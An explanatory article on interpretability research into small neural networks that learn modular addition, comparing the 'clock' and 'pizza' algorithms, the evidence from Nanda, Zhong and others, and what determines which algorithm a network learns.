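# How small neural networks with identical accuracy can learn different algorithms

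## What does it mean for two networks to give the same answers by different algorithms?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's answers match a set of examples. The procedure scores only the answers, not the steps that produce them, so two networks can be equally accurate and still compute their answers in different ways. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have examined this most closely in very small networks that do arithmetic.

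### Modular addition and a small network

The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. A clock face does this with p = 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Counting 12 o'clock as 0, there are 12 × 12 = 144 possible questions. Researchers usually choose a prime number larger than 12 for p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 59, which gives 3,481 questions, and *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used 113, which gives 12,769.

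Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind today's language models. Its input consists of three symbols: the two numbers and an equals sign. The network receives 8 as a symbol rather than a quantity, and looks up that symbol's embedding, a list of 128 learned numbers. Nothing in the set-up specifies that 8 comes after 7, so any order the numbers have inside the network must come from training.

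Attention then combines the two embeddings. At the equals sign, each of four attention heads computes what proportion to take from each position and adds up transformed embeddings in those proportions. The proportions depend on the symbols, so attention can in effect multiply one part of the input by another. If the proportions are fixed and equal, attention can only average the transformed embeddings.

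The next layer has 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. In a network with fixed attention, the kink at zero is the only thing that lets the network compute more than weighted sums of the embeddings. A last set of weights turns the 512 outputs into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers.

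Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and held out the rest. The network's held-out accuracy is the share of those remaining pairs that it gets right. They also used weight decay, which *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines as an added penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. This penalty pushes every weight towards zero, so training favors the solution with smaller weights when two solutions fit the examples equally well.

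### Function, algorithm and circuit

A printed table with 144 entries can list the sum of every pair of hours on a clock, numbered 0 to 11. A simple rule gives the same sums: add the two numbers, and subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more. The table and the rule have the same function, meaning the same answer for each input, but their algorithms differ. A person with the table looks up a stored answer, while a person with the rule calculates it. The table's entry for 7 + 6 doesn't help someone find 8 + 6, whereas someone who can apply the rule to one pair can apply it to all. The same algorithm can also run on different machinery, such as pencil and paper, an abacus or a silicon chip. In a neural network, the machinery is the circuit, which consists of the particular neurons, attention heads and weights that carry out the algorithm.

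The neuroscientist David Marr made much the same distinction between computational, algorithmic and implementational accounts of the brain. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies it to a language model. We make a claim about the model's function if we say it writes grammatical sentences. We make a claim about its algorithm if we say it finds the subject, works out whether that subject is singular or plural, and then chooses a matching verb. We make a claim about its circuit if we point to a set of neurons that encode singular and plural.

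In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 networks that perform the same task using six different algorithms. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and compare it with the sequence from 1 to 10 (or its reverse), and the other two use counting to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva wrote each algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, then generated 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights. Every network scored above 96%, and accuracy could not be used to determine which algorithm a network used.

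Sun and Toneva knew the right grouping because they had built the networks. In general, the line between one algorithm and two is less definite than the example of the table and the rule suggests. Some cases are clear. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats quicksort and mergesort, two standard ways to sort a list, as different algorithms for one function. Other cases are debatable. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) discuss two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 21 and 6, the version with division divides 21 by 6, gets a remainder of 3, and stops with 3 because it divides 6 exactly. The version with subtraction goes from 21 to 15, 9 and 3, then from 6 to 3, and stops because the two numbers are equal. These are two algorithms to someone who regards division as a single step, but one algorithm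 in more or less detail to someone who regards it as repeated subtraction. Blass and colleagues conclude that no precise rule can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm".

Neural networks make this harder because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, they blur the distinction between an algorithm and its implementation. Sun and Toneva respond by tying every description of an algorithm to a chosen level of detail. This seems right, because we can test the claim that two networks use different algorithms once its author says which differences count. The later disagreement over modular addition arose partly because researchers chose different levels.

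### Three grades of sameness

The phrase "the same answers" is also ambiguous, because two networks can agree to different degrees. The degree of agreement determines what evidence can distinguish them.

| Grade | What the two networks share | Where they can still differ | What reveals the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy on the training data | Answers to other inputs | More test inputs |
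| 2 | The answer to every possible input | Logits | The logits |
| 3 | Every logit on every possible input | Internal activity | A look inside the network |

A clock table with only 43 of its 144 entries filled in matches the adding rule at grade 1, because it is correct on those 43 pairs, even though it has no answer for the other 101. Nanda and colleagues observed the equivalent in a single network at two points in training. Early on, the network was right on all its training pairs and wrong on most of the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out pairs reached nearly 100%, a delayed rise known as grokking. Training accuracy alone would not have shown any difference between the early network and the late one.

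At grade 2, two networks make the same prediction on every input but score the possible answers differently. Suppose one scheme for adding hours gives the correct hour a score of 0 and every other hour −6. Another scores each hour by its distance around the dial from the correct one, so that for 8 + 6 the hour 2 gets 0, the hours 1 and 3 get −1, and the hour 8 gets −6. Both schemes choose the correct hour for all 144 pairs, but the margin between the top score and the next is 6 in the first scheme and 1 in the second, and only the second scores 3 above 8. Zhong and colleagues found a difference of this kind between two trained networks. The logit of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs in only one of them. This was among their first clues that one network ran the clock algorithm and the other a procedure they named the pizza.

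Grade 3 leaves nothing to find in the outputs. A simple piece of algebra shows that such pairs exist in abundance. A two-layer linear network, one without ReLU, multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get its hidden activity h = W₁x, and multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get its output W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

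(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Every output is unchanged, but the hidden activity is now Qh. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every set of weights that solves a task in such networks. To show how much these solutions can differ, they chose a perfect one whose hidden activity forms a picture of an elephant when plotted item by item. Requiring low error on new inputs or robustness to noisy inputs did not narrow the choice. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights did narrow it, as did requiring the smallest possible weights, which fixes how similar the hidden activity is for any two items. Weight decay favors small weights, so trained networks may well vary less than the algebra permits.

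It would be a stretch to call the elephant a new algorithm. Q changes the coordinates of the network's intermediate result but leaves the steps the same, so a difference in internal activity is not enough to establish a difference in algorithm. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of networks that are a stronger example of different algorithms. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its color, and running it on every position produces a picture of a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks by open-ended search, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by the usual method to produce the same skull. Because the inputs are the points of a picture, they could also draw the activity of every hidden neuron as a picture, and the two sets looked nothing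 alike. The evolved network tended to handle each regularity of the image once, in one place, while the trained network had split the same regularities into disconnected pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones.

To explain why the difference matters when the skulls are identical, Kumar and colleagues changed the networks' weights. Changing a weight in the evolved network was far more likely to vary the picture in a coherent way than in the other network. This suggests that the two would begin to behave differently as soon as either had to learn something further. The evidence comes from networks that each produce a single image, and Kumar and colleagues present its extension to large models as a hypothesis.

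### The universality hypothesis

Many researchers have hoped that training rarely leads to different algorithms, but how often it does is an empirical question. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated this hope as the much-quoted universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. By a feature, they mean a direction in a layer's activity that responds to something meaningful, such as a curve in an image. They had found curve detectors in four image-recognition networks, and they called their evidence anecdotal.

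Their interest was practical, because reverse-engineering one network takes a great deal of labor. If universality holds, researchers can catalogue what they find in something like a periodic table and reuse it on the next model. If it mostly fails, Olah and colleagues wrote, the field would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) adds that if small networks trained on one task can learn unrelated circuits, a large language model might contain many such circuits for a single task, and finding them all could be hopeless.

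*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under weak universality, networks arrive at the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, perhaps with different internal representations. Under strong universality, the internal representations converge as well. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found support only for the weak form, in small networks trained on group composition, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. All the networks used variants of one algorithm, but they differed in which mathematical building blocks they used and the order in which they learned them.

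For larger networks, most of the evidence is about representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects studies in which networks with different starting weights, widths and architectures developed similar internal activity, and the similarity increased with size and performance. Barez and colleagues caution that recent work has found such similarity measurements fragile. Theory does not guarantee similarity either. According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations, although wider networks were more alike in its experiments. Similar representations are also an imperfect guide to what a network computes, since the same representations could support different functions in the linear networks that Braun and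 colleagues analyzed.

These uncertainties explain why so much of the work uses simple arithmetic tasks. With only 12,769 possible questions, a researcher can test two networks on all of them and know whether they agree everywhere or only on the questions somebody happened to try. Nobody can run that check on language models, so a pair that looks like grade 2 may really be grade 1. The candidate algorithms for a small task are also short enough to write as formulas, and each formula predicts specific logits and internal activity that researchers can compare with the trained network's. For this reason, Levine calls algebra "a cleaner laboratory" and contrasts it with a language model's refusal of a request, which has no single correct behavior to measure against.

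## How do the clock and pizza algorithms add two numbers?

Both algorithms first place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and end by scoring every possible answer with a wave that peaks at the correct one. In between, the clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, while the pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it lies in.

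### Numbers on a circle

In either algorithm, the embedding of a number a contains a point on a circle:

E(a) = (cos wₖa, sin wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 winds around the circle. An ordinary clock face has p = 12 and k = 1, so neighboring hours are 30 degrees apart. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees after the previous one, and the order around the dial is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. Adding angles works equally well on this scrambled dial. Each circle needs only two dimensions, so a 128-dimensional embedding has room for several circles with different frequencies.

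### The clock algorithm

On a normal dial, 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours is a turn of 90 degrees. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Adding the angles gives the remainder automatically, because adding p to a number moves it through k whole circles and back to where it was.

A network has no direct access to the angles, only to their cosines and sines. It can get the cosine and sine of the summed angle from two identities found in any trigonometry textbook:

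cos wₖ(a+b) = cos wₖa · cos wₖb − sin wₖa · sin wₖb

sin wₖ(a+b) = sin wₖa · cos wₖb + cos wₖa · sin wₖb

It then scores each candidate answer c by comparing this point with c's own point on the circle:

clock logit of c = cos wₖ(a+b) · cos wₖc + sin wₖ(a+b) · sin wₖc = cos wₖ(a+b−c)

This logit equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is lower for every other c. The scoring step needs only weighted sums, because cos wₖc and sin wₖc are fixed numbers that the network can store in its last set of weights. The step before it is harder because each of the four products in the identities multiplies a factor that depends on a by one that depends on b, and no weighted sum of the two embeddings can produce such a product.

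Learned attention can. Nanda and colleagues found that each attention head in their network gave the first number a share of roughly

½ + α(cos wₖa − cos wₖb) + β(sin wₖa − sin wₖb)

and gave almost all of the rest to the second number. This formula explained 98% to 99% of the variation in each head's attention. To see where the multiplication comes from, set β to zero and suppose that the head carries forward the sine of each number. Its output is then

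½(sin wₖa + sin wₖb) + α(cos wₖa − cos wₖb)(sin wₖa − sin wₖb)

The product of the two brackets equals ½ sin 2wₖa + ½ sin 2wₖb − sin wₖ(a+b). The last term is the sine of the summed angle, up to a sign. The other terms each depend on only one of the two numbers, and later layers have to discard them.

A single circle gives the correct answer the highest logit, but only by a small margin. With p = 113 and k = 14, the correct answer gets a logit of 1 and an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. Nanda and colleagues point out that adding a second frequency solves this. At k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so its two logits nearly cancel, while the correct answer's logits add up to 2. An answer that is off by 16 still gets more than 0.96 at both frequencies, but a third frequency, k = 52, lowers its total.

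### How Nanda and colleagues identified it

Nanda and colleagues took the trained weights and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each of the ten corresponding directions, the cosine or sine of wₖ(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five clock logits explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

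A formula can fit a network's activity well and still describe something that the network computes but doesn't use. Removing parts of the activity tests whether the network uses them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly increased the loss, the error score that training tries to minimize. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. The pattern was the same one layer earlier. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss, and deleting only those ten made the network do worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, but the same formulas fitted.

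The evidence is strong for the inputs and outputs of the neuron layer, but weaker for the multiplication itself. Only two of the four heads multiplied in the way described above, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two had attention shares that added up to one, so together they passed on a plain sum of the two embeddings. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons behave approximately like products of cosines and sines at a single frequency, but not how a ReLU produces this behavior. Their network is the standard example of the clock, but attention does only part of its multiplication. *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that networks with learned attention and networks with uniform attention run the same algorithm.

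### The pizza algorithm

Suppose now that attention is fixed and equal, so that the network can only average the two embeddings. The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(wₖ(a−b)/2) · (cos(wₖ(a+b)/2), sin(wₖ(a+b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its distance from the center depends on their difference. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with the pairs of hours that add up to 5 on a clock face, such as 2 + 3, 1 + 4, 10 + 7 and 9 + 8. Their midpoints lie on one line through the center, which crosses the dial halfway between 2 and 3 and halfway between 8 and 9. Each possible answer has its own line. The points closer to a given line than to any other form two slices on opposite sides of the pizza, so a network can find the answer by identifying which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

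Two things stand between the midpoint and a usable score. Its direction is only half the summed angle, and the same answer can appear in two opposite directions. Doubling the angle fixes both, because half the sum becomes the whole sum, and two directions 180 degrees apart become 360 degrees apart, which is no difference at all. Absolute values come close to doing this:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

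Both sides are 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. If x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| · cos wₖ(a+b)

(|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| · sin wₖ(a+b)

The second line is the first with the axes turned by 45 degrees. Scoring the candidates as before gives

pizza logit of c = |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| · cos wₖ(a+b−c)

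Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and every other step is a weighted sum. The procedure suits a network with fixed attention because it doesn't require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

The drawback of the pizza algorithm is that its logits contain the factor |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)|, which the clock logits lack. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric weighted sum of the cosines and sines of two angles has the cosine of half their difference as a factor, so this factor appears in the input to every neuron that receives only the average. The problem is worst when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are all at the center, so no later layer can distinguish the pairs, although the answers are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly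 opposite, but nearly opposite numbers have a midpoint close to the center, so all their logits are small.

### A worked example

With p = 59, the sum 50 + 21 is 71, which leaves a remainder of 12. The two numbers differ by 29, so on the circle with k = 1 they are 177 degrees apart, almost opposite, and the pizza factor is |cos 88.5°|, or about 0.03. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and its neighbors 11 and 13 a logit of 0.994, a margin of about 0.006. The pizza algorithm multiplies all three logits by the pizza factor, which reduces the margin to about 0.00015, so small that slight errors elsewhere in the network could outweigh it.

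Each circle puts the same two numbers in different places, so the factor varies between circles. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, the circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When the two numbers differ by 29, the factors for these circles are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. The table gives the factors for this difference and four others. For each difference, the three factors add up to the correct answer's logit if the circles are weighted equally.

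| a − b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Pizza total | Clock total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 | 3.00 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 3.00 |

Each circle gives almost no usable signal at some difference between the inputs: 26 for k = 17, 10 for k = 3, and 2 for k = 44. At each of these differences, at least one of the other two circles still gives a usable signal. For 50 + 21, the correct answer, 12, gets a logit of 0.91 and the best wrong answers, 36 and 47, get 0.70, so the pizza network answers correctly with a margin of 0.20. A clock network with the same three circles would give 12 a logit of 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 1.94. Its margin would be 1.06 for every pair of inputs, because its logits don't depend on the difference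 between them.

### Evidence from Models A and B

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 pairs. Model A, which had fixed, equal attention, learned the pizza algorithm, and Model B, which had ordinary learned attention, learned the clock algorithm. One sentence in their paper swaps these labels by mistake. Both models' embeddings form circles, so the embeddings alone couldn't show which algorithm a network used.

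Only Model A's correct logits depended on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. Combining several circles partly hides this pattern, so the researchers isolated each circle by keeping only two of the embeddings' principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. With a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero at particular values of a − b. With the first six components, or three circles, it was 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with its first six components, and its accuracy with a single circle did not vary with a − b.

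On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The clock formula scores this high because the two formulas share the wave cos wₖ(a+b−c). Even a network with perfect pizza logits would give the clock formula a score of about 80%, so the 75% isn't evidence that Model A is partly a clock.

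Model B fits its formula less closely. With one circle isolated, its correct logits varied with the sum a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost without error, but that the final scoring step becomes imperfect without the other circles.

Model A turned out to have three further circles, one for each of the first three and with twice the frequency. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency brings two nearly opposite points almost together, so their midpoint is now far from the center. It also points in the direction of the full summed angle, and the network can score it without any absolute values:

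accompanying logit of c = −cos wₖ(a−b) · cos wₖ(a+b−c)

In the worked example, the circle with k = 3 contributes only 0.08 to the correct answer, while its accompanying circle would contribute 0.99 at full strength. When the two numbers are equal, the accompanying circle's logit is −1 at the correct answer, so it is useful only as a supplement to the first. The formula explained more than 97% of the variance when these circles were isolated.

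With all six circles, Model A gets every pair right, but the accompanying ones matter little by the end of training. Removing them lowers accuracy only to 99.7%, and using them alone gives 16.7%. The 91.4% above also concerns three circles, but it comes from keeping six components and discarding everything else, rather than from removing the accompanying circles. Zhong and colleagues don't explain the gap, but perhaps some of the weaker components still help. In another network with fixed attention, stopped after only 600 passes through the data, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that accompanying pizzas form early to cover the weak spots and that weight decay later prunes them.

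### How ReLU neurons double an angle

The formula with two absolute values is a simplified version of what trained networks do. In the weights of a related pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons serving one circle, with directions and strengths that followed no obvious pattern. When midpoints were fed through these neurons, the output closely matched a cosine wave in 2t, the doubled angle. This result didn't explain why such an irregular set of neurons would compute the doubled angle.

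Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the reason in the way each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights match. Call the angle of the midpoint t. Each neuron has a preferred direction φ, and its activity is proportional to ReLU(cos(t − φ)), which is positive only when the midpoint lies within 90 degrees of that direction. Its outgoing weights form a wave over the possible answers, cos(wₖc − 2φ), whose phase is twice the preferred direction. If the preferred directions cover the circle evenly, adding up the neurons amounts to taking an integral:

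∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) · cos(wₖc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(wₖc − 2t)

Since t is half the summed angle, 2t = wₖ(a+b), and the right-hand side is ⅔ cos wₖ(a+b−c). The outgoing weights produce this doubling. Two neurons with opposite preferred directions have identical outgoing waves, so a midpoint in either of two opposite slices raises the logit of the same answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The midpoint's distance from the origin multiplies the whole sum, which puts the pizza factor in the logits.

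In Yip and colleagues' main network, which had p = 59 and four key frequencies, the outgoing phase was almost exactly twice the incoming one. For one of the frequencies, they report that the neurons' directions were about 3 degrees apart on average. The sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%. They also wanted a guarantee that didn't rely on trying every input, since exhaustive checking shows that a layer works but not how. Using only the weights, they proved that the error could not exceed 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds are loose, but a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have given any useful bound.

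The result holds for most networks. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, every neuron had the same main frequency going in and coming out. Within those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. Only 54 of the 100 networks passed a rough test of whether the directions were evenly spread.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested which part of the ReLU the network needs. A ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value: ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|. They trained a network with p = 23 using ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed perfect with |x| or x², but with x or x³ it fell to about 4%, the same as random guessing among 23 answers. The absolute-value half is therefore essential, while the straight-line halves largely cancel out across neurons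 with evenly spread phases.

The success of x² complicates the rule that the clock multiplies and the pizza doesn't, because the square of a sum, (x+y)² = x² + 2xy + y², contains a product. A network that squares the averaged embeddings is multiplying, but its logits still have the pizza's weakness, now as a factor cos²(wₖ(a−b)/2). The factor arises because the network adds the two embeddings before doing anything else. For an idealized network of this kind that uses every frequency equally, He and colleagues found that the logits have a peak at the correct answer and two false peaks, half as high, at twice each input. For 50 + 21 with p = 59, the false peaks would be at 41 and 42.

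### Pizza networks with clock-like logits

Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network, which had fixed attention and whose neurons they had just shown to perform the pizza algorithm's doubling. The clock formula still fit better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86% for the pizza formula. When they kept only the absolute-value half of each ReLU, the pizza formula fit better, explaining 99% against 85% for the clock formula.

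They traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. It passes through the straight-line half of the ReLU and adds a term proportional to −cos wₖ(a−b) · cos wₖ(a+b−c), which is the accompanying pizza again. This term makes the logits clock-like. The pizza factor |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| equals a constant, 2/π, plus a multiple of cos wₖ(a−b), plus smaller terms. An accompanying term of the right size cancels that multiple and leaves a factor that hardly changes with a − b, as in the clock.

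This is consistent with the 99% that Zhong and colleagues found for the pizza formula, because isolating a circle removes its accompanying circle. But the complete logits of their Model A varied strongly with a − b. Weight decay may explain the difference, since Zhong and colleagues set it to 2 and Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01. If weight decay prunes accompanying pizzas, more of them should survive under the lower setting, but neither paper tests this.

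A network can also avoid the weak spot without learned attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers ReLU neurons that have separate weights for the two inputs, cos(wₖa + φ₁) and cos(wₖb + φ₂), with φ₁ and φ₂ chosen independently at random for each neuron. The outgoing weights are cos(wₖc + φ₁ + φ₂). The paper proves that such a network adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron still barely responds at some difference a − b, but that difference varies from neuron to neuron. Averaging over many neurons removes the dependence on a − b and makes the logits proportional to cos wₖ(a+b−c), as in the clock. Clock-like logits are therefore not enough to show that a network multiplies through attention.

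## What decides which of the two a network learns?

Model A, with fixed attention, learned the pizza, and Model B, with learned attention, learned the clock. Two networks are too few to show that attention caused the difference, so Zhong and colleagues trained many more with settings in between. To avoid inspecting each one by hand, they turned two of the differences between Models A and B into scores that a program can compute.

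### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. Let Q be the logit of a candidate answer c when the inputs are a and b. The gradient ∂Q/∂E(a) is the direction in which a small change to the embedding of a raises Q fastest, and ∂Q/∂E(b) is the corresponding direction for b. Then

gradient symmetricity = average of sim(∂Q/∂E(a), ∂Q/∂E(b)) over a sample of triples (a, b, c)

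Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. Zhong and colleagues sampled 100 triples per network.

The pizza logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients with respect to them are identical and the score is 1. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing E(a) depends on b. On a single circle, the clock's gradient for a points at angle wₖ(c − b), and its gradient for b points at wₖ(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos wₖ(a − b), which averages 0 over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model B's score is well above the ideal clock's 0, perhaps because its attention does only part of the multiplication, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed.

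Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. Let L(a, b) be that logit, and group the pairs by their difference d:

distance irrelevance = (average over d of the standard deviation of L(i, i+d)) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs)

In an ideal pizza network, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the top of the fraction is 0. In an ideal clock network, every correct logit is the same, so both the top and bottom of the fraction are 0 and the score is undefined. A real clock network's score therefore depends on the remaining variation in its correct logits, and is high if that variation has little to do with a − b. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give a typical range of 0 to 0.4 for pizza networks and 0.4 to 1 for clock networks.

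When the scores conflict, they treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for the pizza and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out the clock. This is sensible because a network with fixed attention gets high gradient symmetricity almost automatically. Its only asymmetry comes from a skip connection that carries the second embedding past the attention layer.

A high distance irrelevance is weaker evidence for the clock. Zhong and colleagues also trained simple networks that concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them. These networks generally had a very high distance irrelevance, even though they had no attention to do the multiplication. *On the geometry and topology of representations* finds a dependence on a − b in networks with learned attention, so the score can also fail in the other direction.

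### The effect of attention and width

To move gradually from Model A's design to Model B's, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate, α. In each attention head, they replaced the learned matrix of attention shares, M, with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary learned attention, and at α = 0 it gives both inputs the same fixed weight. In one set of runs, they drew α at random between 0 and 1 and kept the width at 128. In another, they also varied the width from 32 to 512. The width is the length of the embedding, and the neuron layer has four times as many neurons.

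Most runs reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, and Zhong and colleagues discarded the rest. The networks in their plots therefore all have the same accuracy, but the two scores divide them clearly. Most networks learn the pizza at low attention rates and the clock at high ones. The boundary is almost a straight line that rises with width, so a wider network needs a higher attention rate to learn the clock. The exact position of the line depends on the cutoffs, 98% for gradient symmetricity and 0.6 for distance irrelevance.

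Zhong and colleagues attribute the pattern to the relative influence of attention, which can multiply, and the linear layers, which compute weighted sums. A high attention rate gives attention more influence, while a greater width gives the linear layers more influence because their outputs become longer lists of numbers and each attention share remains a single number.

"The Clock and the Pizza" doesn't test the parts of this explanation separately, but it does test whether the trend continues in wider networks. If the boundary keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should be able to learn the pizza even with ordinary attention (α = 1). At width 1024, training produced such a network after several tries. Its gradient symmetricity was 0.995 and its distance irrelevance was 0.156, both close to Model A's. Learned attention therefore allows a network to learn the clock but doesn't guarantee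 that it will.

The pizza algorithm may also be easier to reach early in training. In one network with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern in the logits that gradually disappeared with more training. This is a single example, but it suggests that a network's algorithm can depend on when training stops.

Some networks near the boundary have intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues interpret them as possible hybrids, in which some circles run the clock algorithm and others run the pizza algorithm. The two can coexist because each circle contributes separately to the logits, and the network sums these contributions. Even a one-layer network therefore need not use only one of the two algorithms.

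The transition doesn't depend on small details of the set-up. It also appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, when they gave the two inputs separate embeddings, and when they added an equals sign to the input.

### Networks without circles

The plots of clocks and pizzas leave out most of the successful networks. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that Zhong and colleagues classified as circular. The proportion was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Other embeddings looked like straight lines, or like Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting one wave against another of a different frequency. Non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates. When Zhong and colleagues included them in the one-layer plots, the pattern became noisier.

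Later papers often omit this. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a two-dimensional circular structure as "a robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. In another of the seven, *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Muşat trained a small network with two-dimensional embeddings, which formed grids as well as circles.

The figure of 34.31% covers only networks that score at least 99.5% on a measure called circularity, so the remaining two-thirds don't necessarily use an entirely different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues compute circularity from the first four principal components of the embedding. For each component, they find the single frequency that accounts for the largest share of its variation, then average the four shares. Models A and B scored about 99.8%.

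A network can fail this test even if its embedding consists of perfect circles. If two circles of different frequencies are equally strong, the embedding varies as much along a direction that mixes them as along a direction within one, so a principal component can be either. A component that mixes them equally gets a share of only 50%. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the principal components of one embedding matched the circles only loosely, while a Fourier transform separated them cleanly.

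*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes the Lissajous curves to plots that pair principal components from different frequencies. If so, the shape comes from the choice of axes, and the network may still be adding numbers with ordinary circles.

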